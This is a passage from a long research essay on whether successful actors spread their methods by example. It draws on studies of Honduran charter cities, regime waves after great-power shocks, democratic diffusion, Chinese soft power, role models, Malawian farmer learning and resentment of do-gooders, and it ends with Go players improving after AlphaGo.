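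Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, calls the zone a small enclave state and asks why Asfura is legitimizing something the court has declared unconstitutional. Pineda accuses Próspera of planning to promote investment at Satuyé, in La Ceiba, without first consulting the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people who live along the coast. Pineda also warns that more tourism, housing and industry would compete with local people for water and energy.

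Critics see the arbitration claim as a further form of pressure. Honduras may have to pay an enormous sum for trying to end the experiment, even though nobody is demanding that it copy Próspera's rules. The amount is roughly a hundred times what investors are reported to have put in, so most of it presumably represents profits they had hoped to make. Whether the claim is a threat depends on the baseline, as in Nozick's argument about threats and offers. The developers compare their position with a world in which Honduras kept its promise, while the critics compare theirs with one in which it never had the authority to make that promise.

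### Rules or territory?

Opponents may have objected to the rules that Próspera was demonstrating, or to the way its backers obtained the territory. The timing suggests the second. Opponents filed their challenges and accused politicians of treason about eight years before Próspera opened, so they can't have been reacting to how its rules worked in practice.

Some critics also had no general objection to business-friendly rules. Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* quotes a politician whose party had backed the zones but who considered them "legal, but not constitutional". The Honduran Bar Association and the country's main business lobby agreed. Honduras has had ordinary export zones with generous tax exemptions since the 1970s, and these never provoked a comparable national campaign.

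But opponents could read the law and object to what it allowed before Próspera opened. Many objected to low taxes for rich investors, and Castro's government tried to reduce tax exemptions outside the zones as well. Pineda wants a different kind of development for Honduras, with investment in farming, public energy, roads and schools. Tercera Información objects to courts that would use English-style common law, a system foreign to Honduran tradition.

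Overall, the evidence suggests that how the zones were created, and the authority they took from the state, united opponents more than any particular tax or regulation did. A clearer test would be for a Honduran town to adopt some of Próspera's business rules by popular vote, while remaining under national courts and keeping the right to repeal the rules. If the same people opposed that too, their objection would be to the rules themselves.

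However, the two explanations can't be completely separated, because a charter city also demonstrates who makes the rules. A town could adopt Próspera's building code without its private government, but Próspera's founders consider that government a large part of what they offer.

Shenzhen's backers faced less of this difficulty. Beijing already ruled the land and could have closed the zone in any year, so leaders who doubted it could let it run without committing themselves for long. Próspera's investors wanted a 50-year guarantee because they feared the city would be closed down. The guarantee made it easier to raise money, but it also required Hondurans who opposed the experiment to accept a 50-year commitment before anyone had seen the results.

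## Do successful powers spread their institutions without pressure?

Zones and charter cities test new rules in a small area, while a great power is an example of a whole system of government. Over the past century, many countries have adopted systems like those of the strongest powers of the time. But those powers also conquered, paid and armed other countries, so it is hard to tell how much their example contributed.

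### Attraction, money and arms

The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term soft power around 1990 for the ability to get what one wants through attraction rather than force or payment. He named three sources: a country's culture, where others find it appealing; its political values, if it lives up to them at home and abroad; and its foreign policy, when others see it as legitimate.

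Soft power overlaps with leading by example, but Nye was mainly interested in how a country gets its way. Another government might vote with that country at the United Nations out of goodwill, or let it open a military base, while keeping its own institutions unchanged.

Critics object that attraction is hard to measure. Film sales and foreign student numbers show that people like something about a country, but not that this changed what any government did. Attraction also tends to come with money and arms. Many western Europeans admired American democracy after 1945, but their governments also received Marshall Plan aid and relied on American troops for protection. Nye himself later recommended combining attraction with force and payment, which he called "smart power". That may be good advice for a government, but the combination makes the effect of attraction even harder to isolate.

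The same difficulty arises with opinion of China. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) describes research by Yu Xie and Yongai Jin, who found that people tend to think better of China in countries where it invests more, and worse of it in countries that import more from it. Investment may improve opinion of China, but Chinese companies may also prefer to invest where people already welcome them. Foreign support can also decide which local admirers of a model get to put it into practice. *Democracy, Development and the International System* (Boix, 2011) argues that when great powers back particular groups in a country, they shift its balance of power and so affect whether democracy lasts.

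### Waves that followed sudden shifts in power

In the twentieth century, changes of regime often came in waves. Gunitsky (2014), in *From Shocks to Waves*, argues that the waves of democracy, fascism and communism followed "hegemonic shocks", which are abrupt shifts in power among the leading states. A shock can spread the rising power's regime by three routes:

- **Coercion:** the rising power gets an opportunity to impose its own kind of regime on others.
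- **Influence:** it quickly expands its trade and patronage, so other governments gain by becoming more like it.
- **Emulation:** the shock reveals which kind of regime works better, and foreigners copy it.

Gunitsky's "emulation" means copying success, so it corresponds to what Simmons and colleagues call learning. Only this route counts as leading by example. Emulation depends on a shock, such as a world war, whose outcome governments can't hide. At other times they can usually hide how well their systems work. A dictator, for example, can publish false harvest figures for years.

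Gunitsky has since described how the routes combined in each wave, in a working paper, *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014), and in an exchange with reviewers of his 2017 book *Aftershocks* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*).

| Shock | What spread | Main routes | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Democracy | Mostly copying | Democracy collapsed in most of the new states |
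| Great Depression and German recovery | Fascism | Copying and German economic influence, then conquest | Military defeat ended it |
| Second World War | Democracy in western Europe and Japan, communism in eastern Europe | American aid and occupation, Soviet force | Democracy lasted; Soviet force upheld communism until the late 1980s |
| Soviet collapse | Democracy in eastern Europe and parts of Africa | The end of Soviet coercion, then copying between neighbours | Some countries returned to autocracy |

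The first wave is the best evidence that institutions can spread by example. More than a dozen new European states adopted institutions such as parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage, although the United States did little to promote democracy directly. But the new governments needed recognition from the victorious powers, which gave them a reason besides admiration to adopt similar institutions.

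That wave also reversed the most completely. Gunitsky calls this "overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. Just after a shock, countries have very strong but temporary reasons to adopt the winner's system, and they do so without the conditions to sustain it. Coalitions that agreed only on removing the old regime then break up, rulers learn how to resist reform, and the great power loses interest. The democracies that America helped to build with troops and money after 1945 lasted much better. Two waves are too few to show that copied institutions are weaker than supported ones, especially as the Depression came between them. But counting the countries that adopt a system soon after a shock will overstate how much the example achieved.

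### How strong is the evidence for the theory?

Gunitsky tested the theory by comparing countries' democracy scores with changes in America's share of the power held by the leading states. He measured power with an index that combines population, industry and military strength. He controlled for influences such as income, economic growth, a country's past regimes and how many of its neighbours were democratic.

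*Robustness Checks*, the supplement to the article, covers about 7,000 observations, each of one country in one year between 1900 and 2000. When America's share of power grew by ten percentage points in a year, other countries' scores were about a quarter of a point higher the next year than they would otherwise have been, on a scale from −10 to 10. This average change is small, but it includes many countries whose scores didn't change. Increases in Soviet power were associated with lower scores. Measuring America's power by the size of its economy gave similar results.

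The evidence on fascism is thinner, with only about 520 observations. Growth in German power went with significantly lower democracy scores when Gunitsky averaged it over five years, but not when he used a single year's growth and controlled for each country's previous score. A low score also doesn't distinguish fascism from other kinds of dictatorship. Tests like these can't separate the three routes either, since democracy would follow American power whether other countries were responding to troops, loans or success, so Gunitsky relies on history to tell them apart.

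One of the reviewers, Kyle Lascurettes, questioned the order of events in the Soviet case. By Gunitsky's own index, the Soviet Union was stronger than the United States in the mid-1980s, and its power fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after the communist governments in eastern Europe had collapsed. Losing those governments may therefore have caused much of the fall in Soviet power. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms may have caused the shock, but replies that other countries responded to it much as they had to earlier shocks.

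For decades the Soviet Union was ready to send troops to keep communist governments in power, a policy known as the Brezhnev doctrine. Dissidents could see Western Europe's success and pressed for reform, but they could achieve little while Soviet intervention remained likely. A good example and willing followers were not enough while a third party was using force to prevent change. After Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned the doctrine in the late 1980s, movements in one country drew encouragement from successes in others.

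Lascurettes also asked why great powers promote their regimes at some times and not at others. Monten answered that power has to combine with a missionary ideology. Gunitsky argues instead that it depends on how constrained and how threatened a power is. After the First World War, the United States had limited freedom of action in Europe and no serious rival, and it mostly stayed out. After the Second, it had more freedom and a dangerous rival, and it intervened heavily. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it had few constraints and felt threatened, and it began imposing new regimes on its own. If Gunitsky is right, even a power with no wish to convert others may stop relying on example once it feels unsafe. He notes that China has so far preferred doing business to promoting its system, but he doubts this will last.

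### Copying success that is not good

In the 1930s many people admired Nazi Germany because its economy appeared to have recovered while the democracies were still in the Depression. German unemployment fell from about six million in early 1933 to under one million by 1938. But much of the recovery depended on rearmament, and the official figures left out many of the Jews and women whom the regime had driven out of work.

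Lascurettes at first doubted that this was a hegemonic shock, since Germany never overtook the United States in power. He later accepted that the Nazi model had gained great prestige, often as America lost it, because people abroad blamed the Depression on the American system. He then asked whether the world might sometimes badly misjudge which regimes are succeeding.

Misreading was only part of the problem, because Germans really were going back to work. A foreign politician who cared only about jobs could have learned that correctly and still copied something terrible. Followers copy whatever does well on the measure they watch, which in the 1930s was often employment or national strength. A superior actor that leads by example therefore needs followers who look at the right results, including the effects on people who have no say in what gets reported.

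### Does democracy spread when democracies prosper?

Gunitsky's theory concerns rare and dramatic events. Miller (2016), in *Democracy by Example?*, tests whether ordinary economic success has a similar effect, using data on 172 countries from 1820 to 2010. He measures the worldwide correlation between democracy and economic growth at a given time, which is high when the fast-growing countries are mostly democracies and low or negative when they are mostly dictatorships. Miller finds that a high correlation predicts the spread of democracy, and he considers it a major reason democracy has spread historically.

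This comes closer to leading by example than most of Gunitsky's waves do, because a country can grow quickly without doing anything to other countries. But prosperous democracies also have more to offer as trading partners and allies, and Miller's explanation includes democracy's perceived international advantages, so some governments may have been hoping for a reward. His result also doesn't depend on democracy having caused the growth. If democracies happened to export something whose price was rising, other countries could still have credited democracy.

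Abramson and Montero (2020), in *Learning about Growth and Democracy*, model how elites judge whether democracy is good for growth, based on the past of their own country and its neighbours. These judgements affect whether elites move towards democracy or away from it. The model implies that another shock like the Great Depression could turn them back towards authoritarian rule.

### What example can do after a dictatorship falls

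Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2016), in *Diffusion or Confusion?*, argue that researchers have overstated the influence of democratic neighbours. Many earlier studies counted a country's democratic neighbours without considering how long they had been democracies. By that method, Mexico's move to democracy in 2000 counts as evidence of diffusion because Mexico borders the United States, which had been a democracy for about two centuries. But the United States had hardly changed in that time, so its example can't explain why Mexico changed when it did.

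Houle and colleagues studied 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004, dividing democratization into two steps, the fall of an autocracy and the choice of what replaces it. Economic crises made autocracies more likely to fall, because rulers ran short of money to pay supporters and police. Democratic neighbours had no detectable effect on whether an autocracy fell, but they made it more likely that a democracy would replace one that did.

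*A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, estimates the size of the effect. In an average year, 7.8% of autocracies fell, and nearly a quarter of those became democracies. If half of a fallen autocracy's neighbours had become democratic in the previous year, its own chance of doing so rose to about 50%. Out of 100 autocracies, about eight would fall in a year either way, but about four would become democracies instead of two. The effect faded quickly and was no longer detectable when the researchers looked back over two or three years.

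Economic crises explain why the changes come in clusters. An autocracy had an 8% chance of being in a serious slump when none of its neighbours was, and a 68% chance when all of them were. Political unrest can also cause a slump, so the researchers checked their result using rainfall, which politics doesn't affect. Low rainfall slowed growth and made autocracies more likely to fall.

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1979 to control American inflation, which set off a crisis across Latin America as governments could no longer refinance their debts. The region had 12 transitions to democracy between 1979 and 1986. In this way, the United States helped bring down several dictatorships without setting an example or trying to remove them.

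According to Houle and colleagues, foreign examples have only a weak effect on whether a regime falls because rulers learn from them too. When protesters copy a successful uprising abroad, dictators study the mistakes of the ruler who fell. After the 2011 revolts in Tunisia and Egypt, for instance, the governments of Libya and Syria turned to harsher repression. Once a regime has collapsed, the old rulers no longer command the police and army, and the people choosing a new system are freer to copy one they admire.

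Some researchers doubt that example plays no part in the fall of autocracies. Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, found that international influences strongly affect whether a country becomes democratic, and that domestic conditions can't explain why transitions cluster. Goldring and Greitens (2019), in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion*, argue that dictatorships often break down along networks of similar regimes rather than among geographical neighbours. Houle and colleagues defined neighbours by distance, so they could have missed this kind of influence. The second step may not be free of pressure either, because regional organisations with many democratic members sometimes threaten sanctions against a new dictatorship.

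### Selling the Chinese and American models

Histories of regime change can't show what would have happened if people had never heard of a foreign success, but an experiment can at least test how hearing of one affects their opinions. For *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues showed people in 19 countries real videos from the Chinese and American governments. *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a brief by the Stanford research centre SCCEI on an earlier version of the paper, describes how the researchers randomly divided 6,276 people into four groups, which watched two Chinese videos, two American ones, one of each, or two nature films. The Chinese videos covered subjects such as competent leadership, falling poverty and new infrastructure, while the American ones promoted civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

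Afterwards the researchers asked people which political system they would prefer for their own country. Only 16% of those who had watched nature films chose China's, compared with 54% of those who had watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by 8 percentage points, though that support had much less room to grow. Among people who saw one video from each government, China's share still rose by 6 points. The Chinese videos worked mainly by convincing people that China's government delivers growth and stability, and did little to persuade them that it was democratic.

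People's views were probably easy to change because they knew little about China. Mazzocco reports that in the group that saw only nature films, 43% believed that China has a democratic political system and 48% believed that its citizens have a right to free speech. The videos were also persuasion rather than example, since each government had chosen what to show. The experiment is good evidence that stories of success attract people to a system of government, but it measured people's answers minutes after they watched the videos, not whether they went on to support any change at home.

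A second experiment had a different result for official media. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos by influencers who portray China positively, and others included Chinese state media. The influencers made people more favourable to China, while state media made them less favourable and angrier. The most effective influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state videos that most harmed China's image criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power.

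That pattern suggests that a power attracts people more by showing what it has built than by threatening or lecturing them. But viewers may also trust an independent traveller more than a government channel, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the content. Four minutes of videos changed opinions a little, but neither kind of video affected how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the 1989 Tiananmen killings.

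### Liking a country and copying it

Views of the two powers have since changed sharply outside the laboratory. In 2025, more people across 24 countries had a positive view of the United States than of China, according to the Pew Research Center's topic page *China Global Image*. The gap was already narrowing, and AP's *Global views of China and Xi improve* reported that the United States led in only eight of those countries.

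By 2026 China had overtaken the United States in international public opinion. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) compares opinion of the two in 36 countries and territories. China led in 25 and the United States in six, the first time in about 20 years of Pew surveys that China had come out ahead (Michigan Public, 2026). The six included India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, all close enough to China to worry about its power.

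Between 2023 and 2026, Canadians' views of the United States and China changed far more than either country's system of government did. The share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57% to 33%, according to Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026). The share with a favourable view of China rose from 14% to 44%, the latter figure from Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026). Pew conducted its interviews from February to May 2026, when the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, Huang attributes the result more to a decline in American soft power than to a Chinese surge.

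So the surveys measure how people judge the two countries' conduct more than which institutions they want. Many respondents who like China better than before still worry about its government's respect for personal freedoms and its interference abroad. The 19-country experiment is more relevant because it measured which system people would choose for their own country, but researchers have not repeated it since opinion shifted.

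Governments can also copy a power they dislike. Guangdong's officials borrowed the practice of leasing land from Hong Kong, a colony that Beijing believed Britain had taken unjustly. In the late nineteenth century, Japan copied Western armies, schools and laws largely because it feared Western domination.

Public opinion probably matters most when a country is already choosing a new system. If Houle and colleagues are right, a better image for China could make one-party rule easier to defend in a country whose government has just fallen, but it will not bring down a government. In Colombia, Mexico and Peru, around 70% of the youngest adults now view China favourably, compared with about half or fewer of the oldest, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026).

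## When is a good example ignored, copied badly or resented?

People can admire an example and still get nothing from it. They may decide it is too far beyond them to copy, or copy what they can see and miss what made it work. They may also turn against whoever set it.

### Too far away to copy

In *Superstars and Me* (1997), the psychologists Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had students read about an outstandingly successful person and then rate themselves. Lockwood recounts the findings in *How Do People Respond to Role Models?* (1998). A star teacher inspired future teachers, but a star accountant had no effect on them. When the star worked in the students' own field, those who thought they could still catch up rated themselves higher, while those who were too far through their studies to do so, or who believed that ability is fixed, rated themselves lower.

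In later experiments, Lockwood made stars from other fields seem more relevant by mentioning an obstacle they had overcome, such as poor university grades. Students with high self-esteem responded well to these stars. Students with low self-esteem, who were less likely to think they could achieve as much, felt worse about themselves. So making a role model easier to identify with can strengthen the model's effect, whether good or bad.

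These experiments measured what students thought of themselves, not what they did afterwards. Rogers and Feller (2016), in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, examined behaviour in a large online course where each student had to grade at least three randomly assigned essays by classmates. Among the 5,740 students who did so, about 68% of those who graded essays of average quality earned a certificate, compared with 45% of the 100 who graded the very best essays. The course had no grading curve, so a classmate's excellent essay could not lower anyone else's mark.

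Only exceptional essays had a large effect. Students assigned essays more than one standard deviation above average earned certificates 64% of the time, and reading poor essays did not help anyone. In a second experiment with 361 people, Rogers and Feller traced the discouragement to participants' belief that they could not write that well. Participants also came to care less about being good at the task.

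Moral examples may discourage people in the same way. *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which Korean undergraduates read either ordinary news or stories about student volunteers. The stories had two versions that differed only in the hours volunteered. In one, for example, a student tutored disadvantaged children for one hour a week, and in the other for about 15. Six weeks later, students who had read about the shorter hours had increased their own volunteering more than the news group, while those who had read about the longer hours had not. But only 54 students completed the experiment, and the main test found no significant difference between the two groups of story readers.

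A second experiment involved 107 pupils at a middle school in Seoul. For eight weeks, two classes discussed the good deeds of people they knew, such as relatives and teachers, while two others discussed famous figures such as Mother Teresa. The pupils rated both kinds of people equally excellent, but thought the people they knew were easier to emulate. The classes that discussed people they knew later reported more voluntary service than the other two, though no greater intention to volunteer. The pupils also had more in common with the people they knew, so the experiment could not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of being easier to emulate.

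Han, Workman and colleagues tried to separate the effects of similarity and attainability in *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality?* They wrote stories that varied the person's background and the size of the sacrifice, such as giving a homeless person $5 or $1,000. Similarity to the reader mattered more than the size of the sacrifice, at least for inspiring small good deeds. *Relatable and Attainable Moral Exemplars* also puts similarity first and suggests that attainability can add to its effect. This makes sense for charity, because a reader moved by a $1,000 gift can give $5, but a new way to run a hospital is harder to copy on a small scale.

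### Which farmers persuade other farmers?

The best field evidence on similarity comes from Malawi. In *Social learning and incentives for experimentation and communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2019) tested who could best spread new farming methods. The experiment covered 168 villages, including 48 comparison villages that received no new information. The researchers promoted pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture) in the drier districts and a way of composting crop waste in the wetter ones.

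In each of the other 120 villages, farmers learned about the method from a government adviser, one "lead farmer" or five "peer farmers". Lead farmers had more education and land than most people, while peer farmers were those whom villagers considered average. In about half of these villages, whoever taught the method could earn a small reward, totalling about US$80 per village, if enough other farmers learned and then adopted it. The other farmers got nothing for switching, so they remained free to ignore the method.

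Villagers considered lead farmers more trustworthy and better at farming, but when rewards were on offer, peer farmers persuaded the most people. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014), an earlier version of the study, compares adoption rates with those in villages that received no information. Pit planting was about 10 percentage points more common where rewarded peer farmers had promoted it, and about 6 points more common where lead farmers or government advisers had. Composting was 26 points more common with peer farmers, 14 with lead farmers and 19 with advisers. *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, also ranks peer farmers first, with higher figures of 14 points for pit planting and 39 for composting.

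Rewarded peer farmers still did better when BenYishay and Mobarak compared villages with similar numbers of communicators per head, so this result doesn't seem to be due only to having five communicators instead of one. Peer farmers were most persuasive when their farms were about the same size as their neighbours' or smaller. Having more relatives in the village made no difference, and those who had talked with their neighbours more often before the experiment did worse. A farmer wants to know what a method would do on her own land, and she can learn less about that from a richer neighbour's good harvest.

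Without rewards, peer farmers hardly learned the methods, and adoption in their villages was no higher than in the comparison villages. With rewards, they were more likely to use the methods on their own land. This seems to have helped convince others, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of showing the methods from that of talking about them. People may therefore need a reason to become an example. A superior actor could reward a few ordinary followers for going first and still leave everyone else free to choose, though it would then be using some inducement as well as example.

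Composting spread further than pit planting, although the evidence that compost raised yields was much weaker. Almost a fifth of farmers already made compost of some kind, while almost none had tried pit planting. Familiarity may have mattered more than results, as it did when American cities kept improvements to letters they already sent.

Another experiment, covering 200 Malawian villages, found a pattern consistent with many farmers needing to learn from several people before adopting a new technology (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021, *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*). If so, several ordinary demonstrations could achieve more than a single spectacular success.

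### The look without the working parts

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe how governments copy institutions badly. They call this "isomorphic mimicry" and compare it to harmless snakes with the colours of venomous ones. A government passes the same laws and opens the same offices as a successful country, but the offices don't do the same work.

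They explain this by what outsiders can see and reward. A foreign donor can easily check whether a country has an audit office, but not whether the auditors ever challenge a powerful minister. If money and approval depend on having the office, the government gains little from the slow and unpopular work of making it effective. Managers learn that their superiors will judge them on procedures and reports, and staff who try to do the real job get no support. The new office also makes the problem look solved, so the pressure to solve it fades.

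Trying to do too much too soon makes matters worse. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this "premature load bearing", like putting weight on a structure that can't yet support it. A new audit office, for example, might have to investigate the country's most powerful people before it has experienced staff or political allies. The office then fails, and officials learn that they can ignore its rules.

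Two programmes in the Indian state of Rajasthan show how a method can be copied without the parts that made it work. Seva Mandir, a charity, gave teachers in some of its small village schools cameras that stamped each photograph with the date and time. A pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on how many days of attendance the photographs proved. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports that teachers were absent 21% of the time in these schools, compared with 42% in schools without cameras.

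The charity and the local government then tried something similar with nurses at public health centres. The nurses stamped the time on a register, the charity collected the records, and the government was supposed to cut the pay of the most frequently absent. At first attendance rose sharply. But Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) found in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* that health officials then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they did not have to be at the centre. Within a year and a half the programme had no effect. The cameras had worked because managers were willing to penalise absence, and the health service's managers no longer were, though they still had the machines and records.

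A country can copy the form of a foreign institution and later make it work. Japan modelled its police on those of Paris and its navy on Britain's, and both became effective. Resemblance alone therefore does not show whether a copied institution will work. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting from a problem that local people want to solve, trying small changes and keeping those that help. This approach gives up much of the time that copying was supposed to save, and the evidence for it is mostly case studies.

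### Why people resent those who do better

Some people understand an example but dislike the person who sets it. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. The words were more negative among people who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior.

That was only a correlation, so in a second study Minson and Monin varied the order of their questions. Some participants rated vegetarians first, while others first estimated how vegetarians would judge the morality of meat eaters. Those who had first thought about being judged gave vegetarians lower ratings, even though no vegetarian had criticised them.

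*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) tested who feels this resentment. In one experiment, participants had to choose the most likely burglar from a set of suspects, and the researchers had arranged the evidence to point to a Black man. Participants who had completed the task disliked someone who had refused to do it because it was racist, but people who had only observed the task did not. In another experiment, participants who had agreed to give a speech against their own beliefs disliked someone who refused on principle, while uninvolved observers liked the refuser better than someone who obeyed.

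The resentment seemed to come from expecting the rebel to look down on those who had gone along. It disappeared when participants had first described a trait or value important to them. A refusal may hurt people less when they have just been reminded of something good about themselves.

So the same act can attract bystanders and offend people who faced the same choice and chose differently. Staff at a hospital that had rejected a safer method for years, while its patients caught avoidable infections, might resent a neighbouring hospital's success with it more than staff at a new hospital would. But these studies measured whether people liked someone, not whether they changed their own behaviour. A meat eater might find vegetarians irritating and still eat less meat because of them.

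### Punishing generous players

Resentment can cost players tokens in a public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran such a game with 1,120 people in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Players were in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens. In half of the rounds, after contributing, they could pay one token to take three away from another player.

In every city, people punished players who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, they also often punished players who contributed as much as they did or more, which rarely happened in Boston or Melbourne. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. People punished generous players more often where the rule of law was weaker and tax evasion and fare dodging were more tolerated. Most participants were students,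 so the results can't be used to rank whole nations.

Revenge probably explains much of this. Players didn't know who had punished them, but those who contributed little could guess it was the generous ones. If so, they were reacting more to the punishment than to the generosity. A generous actor that also penalises others may therefore lose the goodwill its example would have earned.

Revenge can't be the only reason, though. In *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members From the Group* (2010), Parks and Stone had people play a game alongside a member who gave a lot and took little, with no way for anyone to punish anyone else. Many participants still wanted that member out of the group. Some said the member made them look bad, and others said the member was breaking the group's norms.

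### Did imitation breed resentment in eastern Europe?

Ivan Krastev and Stephen Holmes argue in *The Light That Failed* (2019) that whole countries can come to resent a model. After communism collapsed in 1989, eastern European governments tried to become like the West, and few people saw a respectable alternative. Krastev and Holmes distinguish copying another country's means from copying its ends. A country can borrow a technology and use it for its own purposes, but one that tries to become "normal" by Western standards admits that another way of life is better than its own and lets foreigners judge its progress.

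They think two developments made this humiliation worse. The West was changing, so conservatives who had admired a religious and patriotic West during the Cold War were now expected to imitate a secular, multicultural one. Millions of people also moved to the West because that was quicker than waiting for their own country to resemble it, and those who stayed began to fear for their nation's survival. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland could then win support by promising to stop copying the West.

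Public opinion fits this account poorly. In 2003 referendums, 77% of Polish voters and 84% of Hungarian voters chose to join the European Union. In 2019, Pew Research Center's *European Public Opinion Three Decades After the Fall of Communism* found that 84% of Poles and 67% of Hungarians viewed the EU favourably, compared with 51% of the French. These figures are not evidence that the public had turned against the EU's model, though people can like its money and open borders and still resent its lectures.

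The thesis also competes with simpler explanations. Ghodsee and Orenstein (2021), in *Taking Stock of Shock*, emphasise how much poverty and insecurity the move to capitalism caused. Orbán's party returned to power in 2010 after a financial crisis and a scandal in which a socialist prime minister admitted lying to voters. It won about 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into two thirds of the seats. Similar parties also grew in France and Italy, which had not been trying to imitate other countries. Krastev and Holmes also claim that Americans came to resent their imitators, and a theory that predicts resentment on both sides is hard to disprove.

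Even if the resentment was real, western Europe's example may not have caused it. To join the European Union, countries had to adopt tens of thousands of pages of its laws and let officials from Brussels inspect the results. They could have admired western Europe and still resented the inspections.

### Criticism from friends and rivals

An actor may also openly criticize others for falling short. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that public criticism of a country's human rights record often backfires when it comes from a rival. The country's leaders can present it as an attack on the nation and gain support at home by defying it. Criticism from a friendly country is harder to dismiss this way, and the criticized country has more to lose by ignoring it.

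Some of the evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which members of the United Nations examine one another's human rights records. Each government receives recommendations from the others and decides which to accept. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments criticise their strategic partners more gently, but are also more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than the same recommendation from another country. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so this doesn't prove that friendly criticism leads to reform.

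### What separates copying from backlash?

Similarity helps most when followers need to know whether a method would work in their own circumstances, as in Malawi. It matters less when they expect the method to work much the same everywhere. Brazilian officials, for example, did not favour evidence from countries as poor as their own. Similarity can also make people rivals, as with the Chinese city leaders who avoided copying officials competing for the same promotions. Sharing a party is a different kind of similarity, and American states that follow others run by the same party learn little from it about whether a policy would suit their residents.

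Whether an example seems attainable explains why people give up better than it explains why they become hostile. The students who read brilliant essays left the course, but nothing suggests that they disliked the writers. This is a problem for a superior actor because few followers can match its abilities, but they only have to match its method. They may find that easier to imagine after seeing someone with ordinary abilities use it.

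The best-supported explanation for hostility towards a good example is that people feel implicitly criticised by it. Monin and his colleagues could strengthen or remove the hostility by changing what participants had been thinking about. It is less clear that hostility prevents copying, given what Guangdong borrowed from Hong Kong. An actor can still avoid needless offence by publishing its results without ranking those who have not adopted its method.

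The evidence is weakest on whether followers need to feel that a change is their own. English intensive care staff resented a programme that felt like an order, and many Hondurans opposed zones that they believed their country had never properly agreed to. But in both cases people also objected to control, so it is hard to tell how much a sense of ownership alone would have mattered. Ownership also does not guarantee that a change will last, since the American cities dropped most of the new letters they had helped to design.

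## Do people learn from machines that outperform them?

In a few fields, machines already outperform people. The best evidence on what people learn from such machines comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Professionals have recorded their games move by move for decades, so researchers can compare their play before and after that match.

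AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee broke a rule that Go players learn as children, which is to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recalled in a 2020 interview that players thought the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Silver as saying that such moves are now part of Go knowledge, and that top players study the corner patterns of a later version, AlphaGo Zero, as the new norm.

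### Better moves, and more new ones

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether professional Go players improved. They analysed 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For every position, KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, chose its best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's gave 49%, the player's move scored 97.

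The scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Excluding the move in each game that first departed from known play, moves improved by an average of 0.60 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains added up, they would give a player an advantage of about 18 percentage points over an opponent who had not improved.

After 2016, players also tended to experiment earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These novel moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as other moves. They still scored lower than other moves, but the gap shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09.

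Memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement, so they must have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to everyone. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence is little help.

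### Seeing the machine's reasons

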